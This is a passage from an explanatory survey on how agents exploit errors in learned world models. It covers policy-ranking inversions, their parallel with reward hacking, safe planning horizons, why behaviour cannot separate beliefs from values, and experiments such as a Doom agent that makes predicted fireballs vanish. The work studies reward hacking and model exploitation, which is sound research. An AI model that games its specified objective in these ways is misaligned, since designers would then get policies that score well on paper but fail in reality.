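The general proof follows the same lines. If the two gradients at some policy point in different directions, even opposite ones, there is a direction v along which one value rises and the other falls. A small step along v and a small step against it give two policies that form an inversion. The set can avoid inversions only if the gradients are *positively proportional* throughout it, meaning that they always point the same way as each other, though their lengths may differ. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. If the gradients are positively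 proportional throughout a small region, they are therefore positively proportional for all policies, and the paper shows that the two models must then be equivalent. In the river example, equivalence would require the world model to get the ratio of 6 to 3 exactly right.

Inversions can occur even among policies that a sensible training method might produce. A corollary in the paper shows that the theorem holds for each of three common sets of policies: all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state; policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best; and nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. The two misranked policies in the table are both close to the best and nearly deterministic.

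But always crossing both bridges is the best policy in the example under both models. This world model still counts as exploitable under the definition, even though a robot that optimized perfectly in it would lose nothing.

### The parallel with reward hacking

The definition copies an earlier one for reward functions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if, in the same environment, one ranks some policy above another and the other ranks them the opposite way. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. If the designers reward it only for the attic and the bedroom, their reward never reverses the true ranking of two policies. If they reward it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although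 cleaning those two has twice the true value.

Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, but their proof doesn't carry over to world models. It relies on value being a sum of rewards weighted by visit counts, which makes value linear in the reward function. Changing a transition probability affects where the agent is at every later step, so value is nonlinear in the transition probabilities. The 2026 proof works directly with value functions, whether they differ because of the rewards or the transitions, so it covers both cases.

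The parallel does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as the set of deterministic policies. The river example has four deterministic policies, with true values of 11, 8, 5 and 2. Their values in the world model are 8, 5, 5 and 2, so the model ties the second and third policies but reverses no pair. Restricting an agent to finitely many policies can therefore help, but it does not rule out reversals. The misinformed robot has only two policies, and its model ranks them in the wrong order.

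Skalse and colleagues show that, for any finite set of policies, every true reward function has a safe alternative. The alternative ranks the policies differently, but it never reverses the order of two policies and doesn't value them all equally. To construct it, they gradually change the true reward function. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so the construction stops at the tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from the original statement and shows that there is no similar guarantee for transition models.

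The counterexample has two states and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and earns 1 for taking a in the first state or b in the second. One policy earns at every step, another never earns, and a third always takes a, so it earns only in the first state. The first policy is best, the third is second and the other is worst, whatever the transitions are. All transition models are therefore equivalent, so no safe alternative with a different ranking exists. No model could make an agent rank these policies wrongly either, so the example refutes the guarantee without revealing a new danger. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies would allow a safe alternative with a different ranking.

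### Rewriting a wrong belief as a wrong reward

Every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking under the true dynamics. Suppose π is really better than π′, but the world model ranks π′ higher. Let F(s, a) and F′(s, a) be the discounted visit counts of π and π′ under the true dynamics. Define a new reward function

R′(s, a) = F′(s, a) − F(s, a)

It pays for whatever π′ does more often than π and charges for whatever π′ does less often. Under the true dynamics, π′ beats π on this reward by

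Σ (F′(s, a) − F(s, a))²

which is positive because policies with different true values must have different visit counts. An agent with accurate beliefs and the reward R′ therefore prefers π′, just like the agent with the intended reward and the faulty model. For the misinformed robot, counting only its choice of route, R′ pays 1 for driving onto the bridge and −1 for taking the safe route.

This reward matches the model's ranking of one pair of policies but may not match its ranking of any other pair. An exact form of the simulation lemma, from Jamieson's lecture notes for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives a closer translation. It implies that a policy's value in the wrong model equals its value in the real environment with a bonus added to each action's reward. The bonus is the amount by which the model overrates what the action leads to. The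 misinformed robot values the crossing at 7 when it is worth −14, so it acts like a well-informed robot with a bonus of 21 for using the bridge. In longer tasks, the bonus for an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so a fixed reward function usually can't reproduce the wrong model's ranking of all policies.

The translation gives a precise meaning to the claim that a belief error "becomes" a value failure. Whenever a wrong belief puts two plans in the wrong order, some wrong reward would do the same. But the robot's own reward function hasn't changed. The bonus of 21 only restates the robot's mistaken belief, so it vanishes if the robot learns that the bridge holds only 20% of the time. If designers had really programmed the bonus, the robot would still cross after learning this. Both errors lead to the same preference while the robot's beliefs stay fixed, but repairing the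 second would require changing the reward function.

The converse fails. Suppose the intended reward is 1 when the agent takes action a and 0 otherwise, and the actual reward is 1 when it takes action b and 0 otherwise. The two reward functions rank a policy that always takes a and a policy that always takes b in opposite orders, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. But neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state, so it makes no difference where the actions lead. Under the intended reward, the first policy is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second 0 in every world model, so no false belief about consequences could make an agent with the intended reward prefer the second policy.

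### The safe horizon

A designer may not care about an inversion worth 0.03, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a tolerant version of exploitability. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies' values differ by more than ε under both models. Limiting how far ahead the agent looks can rule this out.

The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter much. Write it as h. In these terms, the bound of Lobel and Parr is

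B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

If two models disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction, the gaps add up to more than 2ε. The models' valuations of each policy differ by at most B, so the gaps can't add up to more than 2B. Inversions larger than ε are therefore impossible when B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Suppose the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step (δ = 0.01) and the designer tolerates inversions of up to 1, the largest reward available in a single step. Then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. An effective horizon of 11 steps corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

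The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and the agent must press one of two buttons at each step. One button is harmless, and the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine each time it is pressed. The world model swaps the two. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the harmless button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the agent loses exactly 1 by following the plan the model ranks higher. With an effective horizon of 100, the plans are worth 100 and about 50, so the same 1% error loses the agent about half the total reward.

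The paper also gives a rule of thumb, that inversions larger than ε can't occur if the effective horizon is below √(ε/δ). It is slightly more cautious than the exact formula, as the figures for ε = 1 show:

| Largest error per step (δ) | Safe horizon | Discount factor | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.97 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.99 | 100 |

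Looking ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already argued for short horizons on different grounds. They considered agents that estimate a model from limited data, plan in it with one discount factor, and are scored with a larger one. When the planning discount factor is 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward in each state, so the transition probabilities don't affect its choice. As the factor rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transitions. With ten states and two actions, the number can grow from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. When more policies could be optimal, it is more likely that one looks best because of a fluke in the data, much as in the optimizer's curse.

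Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated decision processes of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65. That gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the true discount factor.

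The safe horizon limits the worst inversion when the agent's discount factor is also the one its designers care about, whereas Jiang and colleagues looked for the planning horizon that loses least when the designers care about a longer one. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.65 in a task where the right one is 0.99 gives later rewards too little weight. Its designers introduced this value error on purpose to limit the damage from its belief errors, much like raising the misinformed robot's penalty for falling. The error also makes the agent pass up real long-term gains. Jiang and colleagues include those losses in their calculation and find that the shorter horizon is often still better when data are scarce.

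Designers of learned world models often keep imagined action sequences short for similar reasons. *HaM-World* (2026) measured the effect of sequence length on four simulated control tasks, using a planner that observed the real state again after every step. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% lower than at the system's usual 6 steps.

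### From possible inversions to actual ones

The safe horizon is hard to use in practice because δ is the model's largest error anywhere, whereas designers usually know its average error on held-out data. A nearly perfect model that lets the agent pass through one wall has δ = 1, so its safe horizon for ε = 1 is 2 steps. The bound can also be far too cautious. The paper compares pairs of transition models in an example with three states and an effective horizon of 10, using policies that have the same action probabilities in every state. One pair, with δ = 0.81, had a largest inversion of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. Another, with a smaller δ of 0.64, had a largest inversion of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. A third, with δ = 0.14, had no inversion.

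The paper covers only finitely many states and actions and leaves continuous settings for later work. This restriction matters because many current world models predict video or compressed images. The main theorem also proves that an inversion exists, but not that an optimizer would find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorem, saying that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that many inversions involve a policy that would do great good but scores badly on the stated reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, and that training is unlikely to produce such a policy by accident.

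*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what designers fear. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the stated reward must correlate with the true one under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the second condition were applied to world models, the two-river robot's model would not count as hackable, because its best policy is right, but the misinformed robot's model still would if its reference policy is the safe route. Applying this test requires knowing which policy optimization will produce, and it is much harder to prove theorems about that. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) present *RENEW*, a method for repairing world models with human judgements, and say that exploitation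 in practice is concentrated where the model has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning that it has seen too little data.

Researchers have begun to check rankings directly. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a robot policy in a video model and in reality. The predicted success rates were too low, but the ranking was accurate. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot policies in two learned world models and in a conventional simulator, whose results were treated as the truth. One world model ranked all eight correctly. The other's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true success rates, but it underrated the strongest policies most. It predicted about 67%, 69% and 67% for policies with true success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, so the best policy no longer ranked first. With 300 trials per policy, differences this small between predictions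 could be due to chance, but a developer using this model would still have had little basis for choosing the best policy.

These results are encouraging for comparing a few finished policies. They are weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers fixed the policies before comparing them, whereas a search generates new ones and favours those that the model overrates. Ordinary prediction accuracy may not reveal the problem either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three world models on reaching distant goals in a simulated pair of rooms, and found that the one with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst planner. With only three models and one task, the study could not establish why.

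An inversion can occur without a false prediction. Many planners, including the one Tian and colleagues studied, score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to the goal in the model's compressed representation. *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models* (2026) proves that this score can rank plans wrongly even without accumulated prediction error. If the path to the goal bends sharply in the representation, a state further along the path can be further from the goal in a straight line, just as a mountain road can lead away from a village before turning back towards it. The planner then picks the plan that makes less progress along the path. More accurate predictions would not remove this fault, because it lies in how the system scores outcomes, even though it sits inside what engineers call the world model.

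## Theory: whether behaviour alone can separate beliefs from values

The robot drives onto the bridge whether it has a wrong belief about the bridge or a reward function that gives a bonus for driving onto it. Engineers who can read its world model and reward function can see which one is wrong, but investigators often have only a system's behaviour. Even a complete record of what the system would choose in every situation is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and values, so investigators need a further assumption to settle on one.

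### Four robots and two patterns of choice

Decision theorists describe an agent by the probability it gives to each possible state of the world and by its *utilities*, which are numbers for how much each outcome is worth to it. The expected utility of an act is

U(act) = Σ p(s) × u(s, act)

The sum runs over the states, p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(s, act) is the utility of the act's outcome in that state. The agent's choices depend only on the products p(s) × u(s, act). If we multiply the probability of a state by a positive number and divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, every expected utility stays the same. The only restriction is that the new probabilities must add up to 1.

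A robot with accurate beliefs and the intended rewards values the crossing at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14. Suppose we raise its probability that the bridge holds from 0.2 to 0.9. To compensate, a successful crossing must be worth 10 × 0.2/0.9 = 2.22 and a fall −20 × 0.8/0.1 = −160. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 2.22 − 0.1 × 160 = −14, as before. The safe route must be adjusted in the same way, to 0.22 if the bridge would have held and 8 if it would have failed, so its expected utility is still 1.

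The same trick works on the misinformed robot, and produces a robot that the table calls eccentric:

| Robot | Chance that the bridge holds | Crossing, if it holds | Crossing, if it fails | Safe route, if it would hold | Safe route, if it would fail | Expected from crossing | Expected from safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.2 | 10 | −20 | 1 | 1 | −14 | 1 |
| Well-informed, rescaled | 0.9 | 2.22 | −160 | 0.22 | 8 | −14 | 1 |
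| Misinformed | 0.9 | 10 | −20 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Eccentric | 0.2 | 45 | −2.5 | 4.5 | 0.125 | 7 | 1 |

The misinformed robot has a belief error, while the eccentric robot has accurate beliefs and a value error. If the same two factors (4.5 when the bridge is sound, 0.125 when it isn't) apply to everything else the eccentric robot values, the two robots will agree on every possible choice.

New evidence doesn't separate the two robots either. Suppose an inspector's report is 36 times as likely if the bridge is going to fail as if it is going to hold. The misinformed robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the bridge holds. By Bayes' rule, the report changes those odds to 1 to 4, a 0.2 probability that the bridge holds, and the robot takes the safe route. The eccentric robot starts at 1 to 4 and moves to 1 to 144. It now values the crossing at −2.17 and the safe route at 0.16, so it takes the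 safe route too. An investigator who saw either robot turn back might conclude that it had been misinformed, and would be wrong about the eccentric one.

This happens with any evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, then divides by a total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihoods are the same for both robots, and the factors that relate their probabilities and utilities still cancel. Only the totals differ, and dividing by a total scales all of a robot's expected utilities equally, so both robots still rank every act the same way. The argument assumes that learning does not change utilities, and *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), an economics paper, notes that it does not.

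Overwriting the stored probability with 0.2 would tell the two robots apart. The misinformed robot would stop crossing, while the eccentric robot, which already stores that figure, would continue. But this test requires knowing where each robot stores its probability, which is a fact about its internal workings rather than its behaviour.

### The assumption that rules out the eccentric robot

The eccentric robot's values seem implausible, because it values the safe route 36 times as highly when the bridge it isn't using is sound. If we assume that an outcome is worth the same whether or not the bridge is sound, we can measure a robot's beliefs with bets. We let it choose between a reward if the bridge holds and the same reward if it draws a red card from a pack, and vary the share of red cards until it is indifferent. The misinformed robot and the eccentric robot are both indifferent at 90%,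 so only the assumption rules out the eccentric one.

Economists call this assumption *state-independent utility*. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage listed conditions on an agent's preferences under which exactly one set of probabilities, combined with state-independent utilities, accounts for them. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the rescaled probabilities and utilities account for preferences that meet these conditions just as well. The probabilities are unique only because the theorist considers only state-independent utilities, so Savage's result doesn't prove that choices reveal beliefs, as many people thought it did. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious but said he would put up with it for want of a better solution.

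The assumption often fails for people. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from those letters. A man is paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers a policy that pays her $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. The usual assumption implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they can then spend it together. Paying her for an accurate forecast wouldn't reveal her belief either, because she would report 90% under a standard scoring rule, which fines her in proportion to the square of her error.

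Some theorists answer that separating beliefs from values makes no difference, because both descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. For example, the man's employer might extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and rely on his wife's opinion to estimate that chance. The employer then needs to know what she actually believes. Anyone repairing a machine also needs to know its actual beliefs, because a new map would not help the eccentric robot.

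State-dependent utility can also arise naturally in AI systems. For example, a software agent might damage a computer network that may be real or simulated, where the damage matters only if the network is real. An agent that is nearly sure it is in a simulation may make the same choices as one that thinks the network is probably real but cares little about real damage. Offering a bet on whether the network is real may not distinguish the two agents, because a prize won inside a simulation may be worth nothing to them.

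In Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the agent ranks propositions, including descriptions of its own acts. The desirability V of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Agents don't have to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, as they do in Savage's theory, which includes strange ones such as a safe crossing on a collapsed bridge. Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) set out when suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist and how far preferences fix them. Preferences don't determine a single probability function in this theory, as Steele and Stefánsson (2025) note in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. If we set the desirability of a certain truth to 0, we can replace each probability P with P × (1 + cV) and each desirability V with V/(1 + cV)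 without changing the agent's preferences, for any c that keeps 1 + cV positive. Suppose a proposition has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, and its negation has desirability −1. With c = 0.5, the same preferences also fit an optimist who gives the good outcome a probability of 0.75 but values it at only 0.67, and values the bad one at −2.

Whether there is a fact about which description is right depends on what beliefs are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard preferences as judgements that explain choices, not as the choices themselves. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft philosophy paper, asks a similar question about probabilities. For *constructivists*, probabilities are only a way of summarizing preferences, so the misinformed and eccentric robots differ only in notation. For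 *realists*, probabilities represent something in the agent that helps to cause its preferences. The paper defends a version of realism in which multiplying all the probabilities by 10 would only change the units, like switching from metres to decimetres, but shifting weight from probabilities to state-dependent utilities describes a different psychology. Realism is right about the robots, because each has a stored number that an engineer could change.

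### Ways to pin down beliefs

Beliefs can become identifiable if the agent can influence the state. Suppose the well-informed robot can strengthen the bridge at no cost, which raises the chance of its holding from 0.2 to 0.6. The rescaling in the table multiplies the probability of "holds" by 4.5 and that of "fails" by 0.125. Applied to the strengthened bridge, these factors give 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 and 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, which don't add up to 1. Factors x and y would have to satisfy both

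0.2x + 0.8y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 1

and the only solution is x = y = 1. Baccelli proves a general version, building on work by the economist Jacques Drèze from 1961. It requires as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It also requires that an outcome's worth in a given state doesn't depend on which act led to it. Baccelli regards this as an assumption of much the same kind as Savage's, and so calls the solution partial.

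Tsakas proposes asking about something else, in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial and has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so her bets on that question can reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that he took the placebo if he recovers and a 56.25% chance if he doesn't. Only one pair of beliefs fits these answers, a 30% chance of recovery on the drug and a 10% chance on the placebo, which couldn't be inferred from her insurance choices. The method still assumes that she has no stake in the drug itself. Ordinary choices can't test this assumption, but an investigator can look for a question where it is plausible.

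### When the decision procedure is unknown too

So far, every agent has maximized expected utility. Real agents also make mistakes in planning, which gives an investigator another unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the agent's policy. The investigator knows the environment and what the agent would do in every state, and wants to work out R.

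Any reward function is consistent with any policy, because some planner would turn that reward into that policy. Behaviour therefore provides no information about the reward without assumptions about the planner. A more capable system that acts on an investigator's guess about the reward could do badly. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which its loss would be at least half the maximum possible.

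Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find three absurd explanations that are close to the simplest available:

- The agent has no preferences (R is 0 everywhere) and its planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
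- The agent loses 1 for doing whatever it does, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any pair that fits can also generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone, and these three pairs need only a few lines more than that. A sensible account of a person's biases and goals probably needs far more, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Such an account would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

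If a planner p and a reward R explain an agent's behaviour, so does a planner that does the opposite of p, combined with the reward −R. The second explanation is barely longer than the first, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent is competently pursuing a goal or incompetently pursuing its reverse.

People still judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them would let an investigator infer the rest from data. But a poor choice of assumptions can mislead the investigator. One common assumption is that people choose better actions more often but sometimes slip at random. An observer who knew the true condition of the bridge and applied this assumption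 to the misinformed robot might infer that it didn't mind falling.

The alternative is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his may be stronger, and she stays in the game. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. Both explanations fit her action, although they assign her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when that chance is above or below one half.

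This works only if the parts of the program are what their names suggest. A variable labelled "chance of winning" may not represent the chance of winning. Human brains and trained neural networks have no such labels.

### What capable behaviour reveals

Behaviour reveals much more if the investigator already knows the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have a world model, and that an investigator can recover it from the agent's policy alone. This holds even for systems designed without an explicit world model. The paper uses "world model" to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. The term can also be used more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world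 model.

Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. Goals can consist of up to n steps in sequence and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer".
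- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. In a simplified version, a robot will try to cross a bridge 100 times and must commit beforehand to getting across either at most k times or more than k times. If the bridge holds with probability 0.2, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is well below 20 and "at most k" when k is well above 20. The value of k at which the robot switches reveals the probability it is acting on.

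For P = 0.2 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.057 when n = 101 and 0.006 when n = 10,001. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.08 when n = 101. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of tasks while being badly wrong about an unlikely disaster. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy needn't contain any information about the transition probabilities.

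Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the third assumption because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to environments that agents can only partly observe.

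This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Richens and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the goal and knows that the agent pursues it well, both of which the earlier paper leaves open. They also assume that the goal is either achieved or not and that success counts the same in every state, which rules out anything like the eccentric robot. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, *inverse reinforcement learning* derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

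The main theorem is of limited use for diagnosing false beliefs, because it applies to agents that succeed in the real environment and so must be roughly right about it. A more helpful variant recovers the agent's own world model, errors included, assuming the agent plans nearly as well as possible by the standards of that model. In the game with 100 attempts, the misinformed robot would switch at around k = 90, revealing its belief that the bridge holds nine times in ten. But a robot that secretly preferred to fail could also switch at the wrong place, and we would wrongly infer that it had a false belief. Richens and colleagues also caution that an agent need not plan with the world model encoded in its policy, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

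### Language models

With a language model, an investigator usually can't take the goal as given. Smith and colleagues compare the problem with the study of animals. Biologists can assume that most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can infer what an animal believes from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, just as animals don't think about how to maximize their genetic fitness. Without a known goal, the investigator must infer both the model's beliefs and its desires from its actions.

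This is harder still for language models because their beliefs seem to depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do, so something a model appears to believe in one conversation may not carry over to another. A chatbot also acts only by speaking, so we can't catch it in a lie as we might a person, by seeing it act against what it said. If it contradicts itself, we have two statements and no independent evidence of which one it believes. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is at best difficult to establish what a current model's beliefs and goals are, and that the question may have no determinate answer.

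They still treat such claims as meaningful, adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Programmers often make such attributions. Someone might say that a model is confused because it thinks a project uses one software tool when it uses another, correct this in the prompt, and get the right answer. The attribution is useful even if it can't be made fully precise. People's beliefs have the same limitation. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

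This answer is better at justifying everyday attributions of beliefs and values than at justifying the diagnosis of faults. Under the intentional stance, the best description is the one that best predicts behaviour, but the descriptions of the misinformed robot and the eccentric robot predict it equally well. A defender can add that the eccentric description is needlessly strange, but that brings back an assumption about what agents are likely to value.

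Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what the agent believes. On this *representationalist* view, an investigator should look for that structure and alter it, as an engineer would overwrite the robot's 0.2 or 0.9. Smith and colleagues accept that such a structure might be enough for belief, but not that belief requires one. A chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack without containing anything that represents it, because the program runs a new search for each move. If a language model's beliefs were like this, its behaviour would show a pattern, but there might be no single structure to alter.

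Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying models that act through software tools, because an agent's actions can conflict with what it said. If a coding agent reports that a file is unimportant but makes three backups before editing it, the backups are evidence about what it believes. They are not conclusive, since training may have taught the agent to back up every file. To find out, an investigator would have to change the agent's evidence about the file and see whether the backups stop.

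## Controlled experiments: agents that exploit errors in a learned world model

Researchers who train agents on simulated tasks specify the goal themselves, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour. They can run the same policy in the world model and in the real environment, meaning the one the model was built to imitate, usually a video game or a physics simulator. If they score both runs with the same reward function, any difference between the two returns must come from chance or from the model's predictions.

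Failures are harder to attribute to the world model if the system also learns its reward function. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) splits the error in a policy's predicted return into one term for the transitions and another for the rewards. When the designers supply the correct rewards, only the transition term remains.

### The training loop

Practising in a model is attractive because real experience is slow and expensive. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, matched the best methods that use no model with about a hundredth of the real data. They set out the basic loop, which goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990:

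1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add what happens to a dataset.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Run the policy inside the model and adjust it to raise its predicted return, until the return stops rising.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the policy does well in reality.

Errors enter the model in two ways. First, the dataset covers only some states. The model is accurate only near those states, and step 3 changes which states the policy visits. Testing the model on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because those data come from the same policies as the training data.

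Second, errors compound. To look many steps ahead, the model has to take its own predictions as input, so an early mistake affects everything after it. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a prediction has a 90% chance of being free of errors after 10 steps but only a 37% chance after 100. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee et al., 2026) measured the effect in DIAMOND, a learned video model, on the game Pong. The model overpredicted the agent's score by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000, an error about 40 times as large over a sequence 20 times as long.

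The two sources also reinforce each other. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses.

### Fireballs that vanished

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent on a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. A third network, with only 1,088 adjustable parameters, chose the actions. They trained this third network entirely inside the game predicted by the second.

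In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. These tricks don't work in the real game. The agent also had access to the predicting network's memory, which made them easier to find.

The predicting network gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each draw. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each over 100 real games:

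| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the end in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Exploitation explains only part of this gap, because at 0.10 the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so nearly every policy looked perfect and there was nothing to learn. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made exploits harder to find. At 1.15, the randomness also made the predicted game harder than the real one, so the agent did better in reality than in training.

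Anyone choosing a temperature by the score in the model would have picked 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. The goal was survival at every temperature, but someone watching the low-temperature agents in the real game would have had no reason to think they were trying to survive.

### Better in the model, worse in reality

Ha and Schmidhuber compared agents after training, whereas Kurutach and colleagues tracked the gap between predicted and real performance during training. They used six simulated robots whose reward functions they knew exactly. The swimming robot's reward, for example, was its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. When they trained this robot with a single world model, each round of policy optimization ended with higher predicted performance and lower real performance.

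They found that training tends to steer the policy towards states it has rarely visited, where the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. They also tried to prevent overfitting in a common way, by testing the policy from fresh starting states and stopping training when it no longer improved. This helped only a little, because the same model, with the same errors, scored those tests. The analyst who refits a straight line to new dosing data has the same problem. Using an ensemble of models worked better than stopping early.

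The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* guarantees that misranked policies nearly always exist, but it does not guarantee that an optimizer will find one. In the swimming task, ordinary training repeatedly found such policies.

### Accuracy and usefulness

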